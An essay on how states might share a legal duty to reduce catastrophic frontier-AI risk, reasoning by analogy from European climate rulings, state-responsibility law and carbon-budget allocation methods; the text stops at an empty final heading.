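# Dividing the duty to reduce AI risk among states

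## What the duty is and what could be divided

Burden-sharing is the problem of deciding how much of a common task each state must do. It has a long history in climate policy, where every country's emissions add to the same warming. It also arises for artificial intelligence because a dangerous AI system can harm people outside the country where it was built. A small number of companies in a few countries develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, but a serious failure or misuse could harm people anywhere.

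The United States, the United Arab Emirates and Switzerland might all share a duty to reduce the danger from a frontier AI system that endangers people in every country, but their roles in AI differ. The United States is home to several of the companies that build such systems. The United Arab Emirates has capital and large AI data centres. Switzerland has strong universities and many users, but no leading developer. Switzerland might owe the same amount per inhabitant as the other two, only as much as its own use of AI contributes to the risk, or very little until a leading developer moves there. No court or treaty has divided such a duty among states, so any answer is for now an argument by analogy.

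The model for that argument is an April 2024 judgment in which the European Court of Human Rights held that Switzerland had breached human rights law by doing too little about climate change. The Court found that Switzerland had its own duty to act, even though no country can solve climate change alone.

### Positive obligations and the margin of appreciation

The Court applies the European Convention on Human Rights, a 1950 treaty that binds the member states of the Council of Europe, which is separate from the European Union. Switzerland is a member, but the United States and the United Arab Emirates are not. Russia stopped being a party on 16 September 2022, six months after the Council of Europe excluded it, according to the organisation's *Russia ceases to be party to the European Convention on Human Rights* (2022).

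Article 2 of the Convention protects the right to life. Article 8 protects private and family life and the home, and the Court has long applied it to pollution. Both articles restrain the state and also create positive obligations, which are duties under human rights law to act to protect people. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025), which the Court's registry compiles from the case law, divides the positive obligation under Article 2 into two parts. The state must have a regulatory framework that protects life, and in some situations it must also take preventive operational measures, such as protecting a threatened witness. The framework matters more for AI. The Court has required one for hospitals, railways, construction sites and dangerous industrial activities, whether the operator was public or private.

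It matters that the duty applies whoever owns the activity, because private companies build most frontier AI and the Convention places no direct duties on them. Someone harmed by a company cannot take it to Strasbourg, but can complain that the state failed to regulate it. *Positive obligations under the ECHR and the ESC*, part of a Council of Europe handbook on AI and human rights, applies this reasoning to AI businesses. It says that states must protect people at every stage of an AI system's life through effective regulation, oversight and compulsory human rights checks by companies. Under the older case law on dangerous activities, states must also study the risks before deciding and inform the public before any harm has occurred. A complainant need only show that the state neglected a reasonably available measure with a real prospect of reducing the harm, not that better regulation would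 have prevented it. This matters for a small country that could never remove a global danger alone.

The Court does not read Article 2 as a guarantee of absolute safety. When it reviews preventive measures, it considers what the authorities knew or ought to have known at the time, and it does not impose an impossible or disproportionate burden on them. States also have a margin of appreciation, which is the discretion the Court leaves to national authorities. This margin is usually wide in business regulation, but it narrows as the threat to the right grows more serious. Drawing on environmental and health cases, the Council of Europe handbook predicts that it will narrow significantly where AI systems pose serious risks. The width of the margin matters because a wide one lets each state largely set its own contribution to a common effort, and each has a reason to set it low.

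### The argument that states must already regulate AI

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), law professors at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that the duty extends to catastrophic risk from AI and exists today without any new treaty. They focus on the possible extinction of humanity, which in their view existing AI laws do not address.

Druzin and colleagues start from the precautionary principle in environmental law, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone preventive measures where harm could be serious and irreversible. Lawyers disagree about how strong the principle is. On a weak reading, it only permits a state to regulate early, which is useful if a trading partner complains about the restrictions. On a strong reading, it obliges the state to act, and may also require whoever creates the danger to prove that the activity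 is safe. Druzin and colleagues defend the strong reading, and argue that shifting the burden of proof makes sense for AI because developers hold most of the relevant information.

It is hard to name an international tribunal that could hear a general complaint about careless AI policy. Druzin and colleagues therefore attach precaution to the right to life, since human rights courts and committees already receive complaints. They rely on the state's positive obligation to protect life, which extends to threats from private laboratories, because the ban on arbitrary killing covers only the state and those who act for it. The European Court of Human Rights has held that even a natural disaster can trigger the positive obligation, so an AI system that had escaped its makers' control should be able to trigger it too. Drawing on cases about hazardous activities, they argue that the state must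 keep assessing the risk and must pass laws on licensing, operation, security and supervision, backed by investigation and punishment when people are hurt. They leave the detailed form of those laws to others.

Druzin and colleagues regard the right to life as part of customary international law, which applies to states whatever treaties they have joined. If they are right, the duty falls on Switzerland and also on the United States and the United Arab Emirates, which are not subject to the European Court of Human Rights. They also hold that a state must deal with threats that start on its territory and cause harm abroad, citing a 2017 opinion of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights. That opinion does not bind the European Court, whose own case law frames the Article 2 duty as one towards people within the state's jurisdiction. The duty to prevent harm abroad therefore has weaker legal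 support in Europe than they suggest.

### The objection from scientific uncertainty

The main objection is that nobody knows how likely the catastrophe is. Druzin and colleagues accept this. They cite a 2022 survey in which more than a third, but fewer than half, of the AI researchers who answered thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. One of the critics they quote, the legal scholar John McGinnis, weighs the certain benefits of AI against a danger experts disagree about, and would put off regulation until regulators know more. The objection also has a legal version. In *Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998), a case about police protection, the European Court required a "real and immediate risk" to the life of identified people. AI risk seems to fit that test poorly, because its size and timing are unknown and it threatens everyone.

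Druzin and colleagues answer the policy objection by distinguishing cost-effectiveness from cost-benefit analysis. The Rio Declaration of 1992, a UN statement of environmental principles, calls for cost-effective precautions. This means states should achieve the protective aim cheaply, but they need not first prove that the benefits of acting exceed the costs. Druzin and colleagues also point out that Cass Sunstein, the best-known critic of the precautionary principle, makes an exception for potential catastrophes to which nobody can assign a probability. This seems right as far as it goes, because if uncertainty alone were a reason to wait, the least understood dangers would get the least attention.

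They answer on legal grounds that human rights bodies have moved beyond *Osman*. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, now asks states to respond to "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life, and accepts that a state can violate the right to life even if nobody dies. The European Court has treated a waste tip and a reservoir near people's homes as dangers the state must regulate in advance.

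The precedents are less helpful than they look, because engineers understood what a waste tip or an overfull reservoir could do to the people below it and were mostly unsure when it would happen. The Committee's express endorsement of precaution concerns environmental harm. Druzin and colleagues also cite *Billy v. Australia* (2022), in which the Committee considered a threat to Torres Strait islanders from sea-level rise 10 to 15 years ahead. But the Committee rejected the right-to-life claim, partly because the interval left Australia time to act, and found violations of other rights instead. The European Court of Human Rights has since set its own demanding test for climate complaints under Article 2. According to its guide, there must be a "real and imminent" risk, meaning a serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable threat to the life of a specific applicant. A person who fears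 a global AI catastrophe might one day persuade judges that it was close, but would find it harder to show a specific threat to their own life when everyone else is in the same position. Article 8, the basis of the climate ruling against Switzerland, may be more promising.

There is no good evidence that a court or treaty body has adopted the argument. The guide, current to February 2025, lists many settings in which the European Court has found positive obligations, including deep-sea diving and school playgrounds, but AI is not among them. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, observed that human rights standards on AI were not yet very precise. A national court may have gone further. Until such a ruling appears, the duty to regulate AI's catastrophic risks is best treated as a serious scholarly proposal built on settled general principles.

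### What the Council of Europe's AI convention adds

The Council of Europe (2024) also has a treaty written for AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, which opened for signature in September 2024. Each party must adopt or maintain measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, in proportion to the harm's severity and probability. Where appropriate, those measures must require testing before first use. Each party must set up independent oversight, report on its progress within two years, and exchange information about significant risks, including those found in research. It must also assess the need for a moratorium or ban on certain uses, but only uses that the party itself considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

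The terms are looser for private companies. Early drafts covered AI activities by both public and private actors, but Stoyanova shows that the negotiators removed the direct coverage of private actors in the July 2023 draft. Under the final text, a party can apply the treaty's principles to companies or take "other appropriate measures", which can include voluntary measures according to the Council of Europe's (2024) explanatory report. Norway and the European Union have declared that they will apply the principles, while Ukraine has chosen other measures.

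The exemptions matter more for catastrophic risk. The treaty doesn't cover national defence, and a party need not apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security. Research and development on systems "not yet made available for use" is also exempt, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A frontier model may already be dangerous while only its developer can run it. According to the Council of Europe report, a system's design should also comply once the developer makes the system available, but the dangerous period may be over by then.

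The treaty also does not settle whether Druzin and colleagues are right. According to the explanatory report, the drafters intended only to apply existing human rights obligations to AI, not to create new ones. If the right to life already requires states to regulate catastrophic AI risk, parties must also do so under the treaty, but the treaty does not create that duty otherwise. No article divides the work of reducing risk between countries. The closest provision requires parties from outside the Council of Europe to help fund the conference at which the parties consult, in an amount that each agrees with the organisation's Committee of Ministers.

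The treaty is also not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe members, according to the encyclopedia entry *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. In late October 2026, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, in the Dutch government's Treaty Database, listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union. The United States and Switzerland had signed, and the United Arab Emirates had not. The Swiss government, which still has no general AI law, decided in February 2025 to ratify, but the consultation on the necessary legislation is due in spring 2027, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page from the federal communications office, OFCOM.

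### From chips to users, and three kinds of duty

What states could divide depends on the stages of building and using an AI system at which they can act. Production begins with chips, specialised processors that very few firms can design or manufacture. Operators install them by the thousand in data centres, buildings with the power and cooling to run them. A developer then uses the chips to train a model, adjusting billions of internal numbers over weeks or months until the model performs well on vast amounts of data. Training requires a lot of compute, the computing power used to train or run AI models. The finished model is essentially a file of those numbers, which its owner can copy, sell or publish and a thief can steal. The last stage is deployment, when the public, customers or the company that built the model put it to use.

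These stages can lie in different countries. An American firm may design a chip that a Taiwanese factory makes, a data centre in Abu Dhabi may use it to train a model, and a clinic in Zurich may pay to use the result. The host state, where a developer or data centre operates, has legal power to inspect it and give it orders. Switzerland can regulate the clinic. The explanatory report to the AI convention gives examples of the activities that the treaty covers, from planning and design to retirement. The list is open-ended, but it does not mention chips or data centres, the two stages at which a few states have their greatest control over AI.

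A state's duty could take at least three forms:

- **Controlling a danger at its source.** The state licenses, inspects and if necessary stops the developer or data centre that creates the risk.
- **Accepting a limit on an activity.** The state keeps something within an agreed ceiling, for instance the compute that developers on its territory use for training, much as it might cap its emissions.
- **Paying for common work.** The state contributes money or experts to safety research and monitoring that benefit every country.

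States can easily divide a ceiling or a budget into percentages once they agree on an allocation criterion. This is the measurable fact, such as population or computing power, by which they divide a duty. Control at the source is harder to divide because if the dangerous model sits on servers in California, the United States has to supervise it, and Switzerland cannot carry out two per cent of the inspection. Switzerland can still help pay for the inspectors' research, or restrict how Swiss companies use the model. Population might be a sensible basis for splitting a research budget, but not for deciding who inspects a data centre in Abu Dhabi.

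## How the European Court gave each state its own share of a global problem

Switzerland emitted 0.09 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide in 2023, according to Johannes Reich's *Human rights as procedural due process in climate mitigation policies*. The women who sued it had to show how one country's climate policy could violate their rights when nearly every country adds to the same warming. Anyone who argues that a particular state owes a share of the work on AI risk faces a similar difficulty.

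In 2016 more than 1,000 Swiss women of pensionable age formed an association, KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz, to press for deeper cuts in emissions. They argued that heatwaves are especially dangerous for older women. The Swiss courts dismissed their case without examining whether the country's climate policy was adequate, because they did not think the policy affected the women enough to make them victims. In November 2020 the association and four of its members took the case to the European Court of Human Rights. The Court's judgment of 9 April 2024, *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland*, rests on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The judgment binds only Switzerland, but Reich points out that the Court's interpretation of the Convention affects all 46 member states of the Council of Europe.

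The Court did not decide whether Article 2, the right to life, also applied. It thought it "more questionable" whether the Swiss failings had life-threatening consequences of the kind Article 2 requires, and Article 8 was enough to decide the case. It still drew on its Article 2 cases, because the positive obligations under the two articles are very similar. A complaint about AI could also rely on Article 8, which covers serious effects on health, well-being and quality of life, so the complainant would not have to prove a threat to their own life.

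Getting such a complaint heard would be harder. The Court rejected the four individual women's complaints because climate change did not expose them to harm intensely enough, and heard only the association's. Wewerinke-Singh (2025), in *Climate Protection Obligations under the European Convention on Human Rights*, notes that the Court later refused to treat associations as generously in *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy*, a case about hazardous waste dumping in Campania. The Court explained that climate change was special because it is a common concern of humankind whose burden falls across generations. An association worried about AI would have to persuade the judges that AI risk is more like climate change than toxic waste.

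### Causation without a "but for" test

The Court's earlier environmental cases usually involved a single source of harm, such as a factory or a waste tip, so the judges could identify the people nearby and the measure that would have protected them. Greenhouse gases come from millions of sources, including ordinary activities such as heating and farming, and they harm people only through a long chain of events. The Court therefore decided not to apply its older case law unchanged.

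It broke causation into four links:

- the link between emissions and climate change
- the link between climate change and people's enjoyment of their rights
- the link between the harm to particular people and what a particular government did or failed to do
- the division of responsibility among the many states whose emissions contribute

The Court relied mainly on reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN-backed body that reviews climate science, to establish the first two links. Switzerland did not dispute the reports' findings.

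The link between the women and the Swiss government was harder to establish. Lawyers often test causation by asking whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's failure. Hardly any country's climate policy would count as a cause under that test, since other countries' emissions would have caused dangerous warming anyway. The Court accepted that the connection is weaker and less direct than it is for local pollution. But it reasoned that a state's duty is to reduce risk, so a state that neglects the duty makes the risk worse even if nobody can trace a particular death to it. It therefore declined to apply a strict "but for" test, though it still required a severe enough risk and some causal relationship between that risk and the state's failure. The Swiss government also made the "drop in the ocean" argument, that a single country can do little about the global climate. The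 Court answered with its older test, which asks whether action by the state would have had a real prospect of reducing the harm.

While the Swiss case was pending, Orla Kelleher asked in *Incorporating climate justice into legal reasoning* whether national courts could borrow the European Court's lenient treatment of causation. Wealthy governments could then no longer escape responsibility merely because many others had contributed to the harm.

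This reasoning fits AI unevenly. Every country contributes to climate change, because a tonne of carbon dioxide adds to warming wherever it is released, but an AI catastrophe could begin with one model in one laboratory. A case against the state hosting that laboratory would then look more like the older cases about factories, and a complainant might even satisfy the "but for" test by showing that an inspection would have found the fault. Switzerland could contribute less to such a catastrophe than it does to climate change, or nothing at all. The relaxed test would help a complainant against Switzerland only if some Swiss measure, such as paying for safety research, had a real prospect of reducing the danger. Governments also don't yet have an agreed account of catastrophic AI risk comparable to the IPCC's account of climate change, so the parties would have to argue over the causal links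 that Switzerland conceded in the climate case.

### Two legal grounds for a separate share

Switzerland also questioned how much responsibility one state could bear for a problem that needs action by all states. The European Court of Human Rights relied on two bodies of law to answer.

The Court began with the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which rests on the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities. Under this principle all states must act, but how much each must do depends on its responsibility and means. States reaffirmed the principle in the 2015 Paris Agreement. The Court inferred that each state has its own share of responsibilities, and that the state's own capabilities determine what it must do. A government cannot excuse itself by pointing to what other countries do or fail to do, including countries outside the European Convention on Human Rights.

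The Court then turned to the general law on wrongdoing by several states, relying mainly on the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a set of articles with commentary by a UN body of legal experts. Article 47 covers cases where several states are responsible for the same wrongful act. According to the commentary, each state is responsible separately, for its own conduct and under its own obligations. The commentary also mentions a different case, in which several states cause the same damage by separately discharging pollutants into one river. Climate change resembles the river case, so the Court was relying more on the commentary's general rule of separate responsibility than on Article 47 itself.

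The Court had already applied the rule in *M.S.S. v. Belgium and Greece* (2011), where Belgium and Greece each had to answer for their part in what happened to an asylum seeker whom Belgium had sent back to degrading conditions in Greece. In the climate judgment, the Court added that a state's jurisdiction is mainly territorial, so its climate responsibilities lie within its own territory. In *Duarte Agostinho*, decided the same day, the Court would not let young people in Portugal sue 32 other countries over their emissions. Each state therefore owes its share of the global effort to the people within its own jurisdiction.

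Under Article 8, each state must "do its part" to protect those people, above all by adopting and applying rules capable of limiting climate change. The Court said it could not judge whether one country had done enough by the Paris Agreement's global temperature goals alone. Each state must set its own pathway to carbon neutrality, based on its emissions and circumstances, and should in principle reach it within three decades. States have a wide margin of appreciation in choosing the means but a narrow one in setting the aim. The Court justified the narrow margin partly by the gravity of the threat and partly by the targets that states had already accepted.

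The judges faulted Switzerland for, among other things, having set no carbon budget (a limit on the total carbon dioxide it could still emit) or equivalent, but they did not calculate its share themselves. Wewerinke-Singh regards this restraint as a partial answer to Judge Tim Eicke, who dissented because he thought the majority was making law and taking decisions that belong to elected governments. The drawback is that Switzerland, though it now knows it has a share, can largely decide how big that share is.

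### How a Dutch court arrived at 25 per cent

The Dutch Supreme Court had gone further in December 2019. Urgenda, an environmental foundation, had sued the state on behalf of the country's residents. The court upheld an order that the state cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25 per cent from their 1990 level by the end of 2020. It held that Articles 2 and 8 together oblige the Netherlands to do "its part" against dangerous climate change. It also cited the commentary to Article 47, so its judgment already contained much of the Strasbourg court's reasoning.

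The Dutch judges accepted that dividing the world's emission cuts among countries is in principle a political task. They thought a court could step in only in clear-cut cases, where there was enough agreement to identify the minimum a state must do. They found that agreement in a 2007 IPCC report. One of its scenarios had developed countries as a group cutting their emissions by 25 to 40 per cent by 2020, which offered a good chance of keeping warming below 2°C. The range was not legally binding, but governments repeatedly referred to it at UN climate conferences, and in Cancún in 2010 they urged developed countries to raise their targets in line with it. The European Court sometimes uses widely shared international standards to interpret the Convention, even when those standards do not bind the state concerned. The Supreme Court treated the range as common ground of this kind and required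 the state to cut emissions by at least 25 per cent by 2020.

The state objected that the range applied to developed countries as a group and did not specify what any one of them had to do. The judges replied that the climate treaties make states individually responsible. The Netherlands was rich, had very high emissions per person, and had not explained why it should do less than the group. Its record also counted against it, because it had aimed for a 30 per cent cut until 2011 and then fell back on the EU's collective target of 20 per cent without giving a scientific reason. Even the government's straight-line path to its later targets would have required a 28 per cent cut by 2020.

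Applying a group's target to one member is a rough method. It is fair enough as a minimum for a rich country with high emissions, but would be hard to justify for a poorer member of the same group. The order left the government free to choose how to comply. According to International IDEA's *Urgenda Foundation v State of the Netherlands (Supreme Court, 2019)*, the Netherlands adopted a Climate Act and a detailed Climate Agreement in 2019. Both were already in preparation, but the litigation added pressure to carry them out faster and do more.

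The Dutch judges could name a figure because scientists had worked out a range, governments had repeatedly endorsed it, and it was clear which countries it covered. No such range exists for frontier AI, so a judge would have no comparable basis for ordering the Netherlands to do a certain percentage of the world's AI safety work.

### What is missing for AI

The principle of common but differentiated responsibilities comes from treaties that Switzerland had ratified. The European Court could infer that each state had a share because the states had already agreed to share the work. States have made no such agreement about AI. A judge who applied the principle to AI would also have to decide what counts as responsibility, even if it is arguably common sense that a rich state with many AI developers should do more than a poor state with none. Climate negotiators could at least measure emissions.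 In AI, responsibility could mean training models, hosting data centres or using the results, and the United Arab Emirates would have a different share under each definition.

The law of state responsibility does not depend on a climate treaty, so it looks easier to transfer to AI. Suppose thieves copy a model from a badly secured American laboratory and run it in an Abu Dhabi data centre that never checks its customers. If both states had a legal duty to prevent this, each would be responsible for its own failure and could not use the other's as an excuse. But that duty would have to come from elsewhere. The International Law Commission says in its general commentary that the articles on state responsibility set out secondary rules, which determine when a state is responsible for a breach and what follows from it.

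This law also doesn't define how much prevention each state owed, and it has gaps even on what happens after a breach. A textbook chapter, *State Responsibility*, reports the criticism that the articles give little guidance on states that together cause an indivisible injury, and refers readers to separate guiding principles by André Nollkaemper and other scholars. Harm from the stolen model would probably be indivisible, because nobody could tell which deaths were due to the laboratory's poor security and which to the data centre's carelessness.

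Druzin and colleagues would derive the missing obligation from the right to life. Even if they are right, the size of the duty is still unknown. One way to estimate it is to apply the standard of due diligence, the care that a responsible government would take given what it knows and can do. The European Court of Human Rights already asks in environmental cases whether the authorities acted with due diligence and considered all the competing interests. For AI, the United States might have to inspect developers and be able to halt a dangerous training run. Switzerland might have to study the risks to its hospitals and banks and contribute its scientists' expertise. The standard adapts well to states in such different positions, but their separate efforts may not add up to enough. Every state could be diligent by its own standards and most of the danger could still remain, because nobody has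 worked out how much must be done in total.

Due diligence can at least make a government explain its policy, and this seems the most transferable part of the climate cases. Besides relying on the international range, the Dutch Supreme Court held that the state had to show why a smaller emissions cut was still responsible, which the state failed to do. A court could ask the same of a government's AI policy without naming a percentage. The government would have to explain what risks it had identified, what it had decided to do about them, and why it thought that was enough.

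Customary law on preventing harm across borders is another possible basis for such a duty, and it also binds the United States and the United Arab Emirates. It requires a state to take care that activities under its control do not damage other countries. The Dutch Supreme Court used this rule to support its view that each country is responsible for its part of climate change. In an advisory opinion of July 2025, the International Court of Justice held that customary law requires states to use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate system, in accordance with their differing responsibilities and capabilities. Both decisions concern the environment. The same rule might cover an AI-assisted attack on another country's power grid, but the climate opinion alone would not establish that. The rule also applies mainly to the state where the dangerous activity takes place, so it would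 help define the duties of the United States much more than those of Switzerland.

Summit declarations resemble the conference decisions in *Urgenda* in that neither are binding. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union recognised that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm and said they would work together on the risks. The United States, China, the United Arab Emirates and Switzerland all signed. A court could cite the declaration as evidence that these governments knew of the danger, but could not use it to work out each state's share, because the signatories set no target and did not say which countries should do more. They placed a particularly strong responsibility on developers of the most powerful systems, which are more often companies than states.

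A vague share is convenient for governments. Kelleher, drawing on the philosopher Henry Shue, describes how wealthy countries have said they would do their fair share of climate action once someone had calculated it, and have meanwhile done little for fear of doing too much. Governments could say the same about AI for many years. In the Swiss case, the European Court addressed this problem by requiring each state to begin with its own plan, without waiting for states to agree on everyone's share.

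### What a state owes when others do less

Some states will probably not do their part. The European Court of Human Rights made clear that this does not reduce what the others owe, but it did not say whether their share grows. Its statement that a state's own capabilities determine its measures, whatever other states do, suggests that the share stays the same. The Dutch figure of 25 per cent also supports this reading. It came from a scenario in which other countries also acted, and the judges did not raise it to make up for those that fell behind, although their reason was respect for the government's discretion.

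Philosophers have debated the same question about individuals, mostly in discussions of aid to people in need. Suppose Switzerland, the United Arab Emirates and the United States agree to pay $30 million each for a $90 million programme to detect dangerous AI capabilities, and the United States then pays nothing. If each state had to do as much good as it could, the other two might owe $45 million each. Liam Murphy (2000), in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory*, thinks of beneficence, the duty to help others, as a shared project, and argues that it is unfair to demand more of those who comply because others do not. On his view, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates would still owe $30 million each.

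A blog post, *fair shares and others responsibilities* (2008), makes the opposing case. It may be unfair for those who comply to suffer for other people's failings, but it is also unfair for people in desperate need to suffer for them, and they have far more to lose. If an extra $15 million from each of the two paying states would keep the detection programme running, the people it protects might reasonably object to being left at risk for the sake of fairness between governments.

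David Miller's *Taking up the slack* (2013) considers a similar situation, in which many agents could avert a harm by acting together and can divide the responsibility fairly, but some fail to act. Miller opposes requiring the others to take up the slack. Murphy objects that the extra burden is unfair, while Miller holds that the primary responsibility stays with those who defaulted and does not pass to those who have already done their share. In the example, America still owes the missing $30 million.

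Miller seems right about where the responsibility lies, but that may not settle what the other states should do. The United States could still owe the money even if Switzerland had a duty to cover part of it in an emergency. *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping* argues that those who are to blame for not contributing treat the contributors unfairly because they leave slack that the contributors must take up. Switzerland could then have both a duty to pay more and a justified complaint against the United States for putting it in that position.

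Human rights law adds some support to the case for a state doing more when others do too little, because the people who can bring a complaint are residents, not other governments. A Swiss resident in danger has a claim to protection from Switzerland, and it is not obvious why the United States' failure to do its share should weaken that claim. The European Court of Human Rights has said that the scope of a state's positive obligations depends partly on where the threat comes from and how far the state can reduce it. That leaves room to expect more of Switzerland when others neglect a danger, though the same case law rules out an impossible or disproportionate burden. No judgment discussed here has ordered a state to do another state's share, and a court might hesitate to do so because a government that expects others to fill the gap has less reason to do its own part.

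Whether one state can make up for what another fails to do also depends on the task. Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates could replace missing money for the detection programme, but they could not replace American supervision of American laboratories. They could still prepare their hospitals and power grids for an attack. Under the Court's causation test, a complainant who wanted them to do so would have to show that these preparations had a real prospect of reducing the danger even while the laboratories went unsupervised.

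## How a national share is calculated in climate cases

The European Court of Human Rights found that Switzerland had its own share of the world's climate effort, but did not decide how large it was. The women who brought the case estimated that Switzerland could emit another 0.44 gigatonnes (billion tonnes) of carbon dioxide from the start of 2020, and that its existing plans would use this up by about 2034. The arithmetic is simple, and nearly all the disagreement is about which inputs to use.

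### From a global budget to a national one

Warming depends mostly on the total carbon dioxide people have emitted, and much less on when they emitted it. Scientists can therefore estimate how much more the world can emit before it passes a given temperature. In 2021 the IPCC put this remaining budget, counted from the start of 2020, at 500 gigatonnes for a 50 per cent chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C, 400 for a 67 per cent chance and 300 for an 83 per cent chance. Choosing among these figures means deciding how much risk to accept, so science alone cannot settle even the global budget.

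A national carbon budget is a slice of the global one:

national budget = national share × remaining global budget

The share comes from an allocation criterion. If the criterion is population, the share is the country's population divided by the world's. A calculation can also combine several criteria by giving each a weight, with the weights adding up to 1:

national share = (weight A × share under criterion A) + (weight B × share under criterion B) + …

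Suppose Switzerland's share is 0.11 per cent by population and 0.03 per cent (an invented figure) by some measure of wealth. With equal weights, its share is 0.07 per cent, or 0.28 gigatonnes of a 400-gigatonne budget, compared with 0.44 gigatonnes by population alone.

The result also depends on the start date. Dividing up only what remained in 2020 ignores how much each country had already emitted. To count from an earlier year, the calculation adds the world's emissions since that year back into the budget, divides the larger total, and then subtracts what the country itself has emitted since:

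national budget = national share × (remaining global budget + world emissions since the start date) − national emissions since the start date

If the world can emit 400 more gigatonnes and has emitted 100 since the start date, a country with a 1 per cent share gets 5 of the 500 total. If it has already emitted 2, it has 3 left, whereas dividing only the remaining 400 would have given it 4.

The same formula could divide a duty to reduce AI risk. But there is no scientific figure to replace the global budget, so governments could apply the formula only to a total they had agreed on themselves, such as a joint research fund.

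### Population, history, wealth and past use

The simplest criterion is equal shares per person. The philosopher Peter Singer defended it in *One World* (2002), arguing that everyone has the same claim to the atmosphere's capacity to absorb emissions. Another philosopher, Simon Caney, objects that it makes little sense to equalise emissions while ignoring everything else people have. A poor farmer with no alternative to diesel may need a larger allowance than a banker who can afford an electric car. The Swiss applicants used equal shares for their estimate, although they also thought the criterion too lenient on Switzerland. They argued that a climate policy that failed even this test was plainly inadequate.

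Historical responsibility gives a smaller emissions allowance to countries that have already emitted a lot. Brazil proposed a version in 1997, during the negotiations for the Kyoto Protocol, under which developed countries would have divided their cuts according to how much warming each had caused. Henry Shue defends the principle that those who created a problem and benefited from it should bear the cost of solving it. The usual objection is that many of the emitters are dead and could not have known they were doing harm. Counting only emissions since 1990, when the IPCC published its first report, meets part of this objection but leaves out more than a century of industrial emissions.

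Under the capability criterion, richer countries must do more because they can cut emissions with less hardship. One way to turn this into a budget is to divide each country's population by its income per person, then scale the results so that the shares add up to 100 per cent. Caney uses ability to pay to divide the part of the burden that nobody can fairly assign to past polluters. The criterion's weakness is that it ignores conduct, so a rich country that cleaned up its power stations decades ago must do as much as an equally rich one that did nothing. Capability need not mean wealth, though. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Watch this space, Take 2*, the legal scholar Başak Çalı quotes campaign groups who suggested that Switzerland could instead investigate how far it was able to reduce emissions from every source.

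Grandfathering gives countries shares in proportion to their past emissions, and it has few open defenders. Luc Bovens argued in 2011 that past use can create some claim to continued use, much as working a piece of land can, but he defended only a limited version. Lavanya Rajamani and colleagues, in a 2021 study of fair shares, excluded grandfathering because they found no support for it in the principles of international environmental law. Governments nevertheless introduce it whenever they set a target as a percentage cut from a past year, since a country that emitted more in that year may emit more later. The Dutch order in *Urgenda* to cut emissions by 25 per cent from the 1990 level also had this form.

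Grandfathering usually favours rich countries, but it would give Switzerland slightly less than equal shares would. Switzerland produces 0.09 per cent of the world's emissions, so it would receive about 0.36 of the 400 gigatonnes. Its share is low partly because the figure counts only emissions inside Switzerland and leaves out those released abroad in making the goods it imports.

### The Swiss calculation

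Switzerland has about 0.11 per cent of the world's population, so its share of a global budget of 400 gigatonnes is 0.44 gigatonnes. For an 83 per cent chance of meeting the 1.5°C limit, the global budget is 300 gigatonnes and the Swiss share is 0.33. The larger budget is equal to about 51 tonnes for each person in the world in 2020.

The applicants compared these amounts with a path on which Switzerland cut its carbon dioxide emissions by 34 per cent by 2030 and 75 per cent by 2040. The European Court of Human Rights recorded in its judgment that the larger budget would run out around 2034 and the smaller one around 2030. Swiss law sets a net-zero target for 2050. Even with the larger budget, Switzerland would spend some 16 years relying on other countries to emit less than their own equal shares.

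Switzerland would overshoot even though its emissions per person, counting only what is emitted within its borders, are below the world average. The world emits about 40 gigatonnes a year, which would exhaust a budget of 400 gigatonnes in a decade. Even a country with average emissions per person therefore needs steep cuts, and a country cannot defend its target just by showing that its people emit no more than others.

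### What the Court required

Citing a 2012 policy paper, the Swiss government argued that there was no established method for calculating one country's carbon budget. It acknowledged that it had not set a budget, but maintained that its climate policy was similar in approach to setting one. The European Court of Human Rights was not convinced that a country could regulate emissions effectively without quantifying its limits, "through a carbon budget or otherwise". It added that Switzerland's pledges under the Paris Agreement could hardly make up for the lack of a quantified limit.

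The Strasbourg court found support in *Neubauer* (2021), a ruling by Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. Government-appointed environmental experts had used population to give Germany a budget of 6.7 gigatonnes from 2020, for a 67 per cent chance of keeping warming below 1.75°C. The German judges recognised that this figure involved uncertainties and value judgments, so they did not treat it as an exact ceiling, but they still used it to examine the country's climate law. They found that the emissions permitted up to 2030 would use up nearly the whole budget. Young people would then face drastic restrictions on their freedom, so the legislature had to specify the cuts after 2030 in more detail. The German constitution did not prescribe a formula for dividing the global budget, but the judges held that Germany could not choose its share arbitrarily. They took some guidance from the principle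 of common but differentiated responsibilities. The Strasbourg court was convinced by their answer to the claim that a national share cannot be calculated, and drew on the same principle.

Quantification is one part of a general test that the Court set out earlier in the judgment for every member state. National authorities must have due regard to the need for a timetable to carbon neutrality and for a carbon budget covering the same period, "or another equivalent method of quantification". They also need intermediate targets, evidence that they are meeting them, regular updates and timely action. The Court assesses all of this together, so a gap in one respect doesn't automatically put a state in breach. It did not prescribe a formula or order Switzerland to stay within 0.44 gigatonnes.

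### Whether the figure has to be fair

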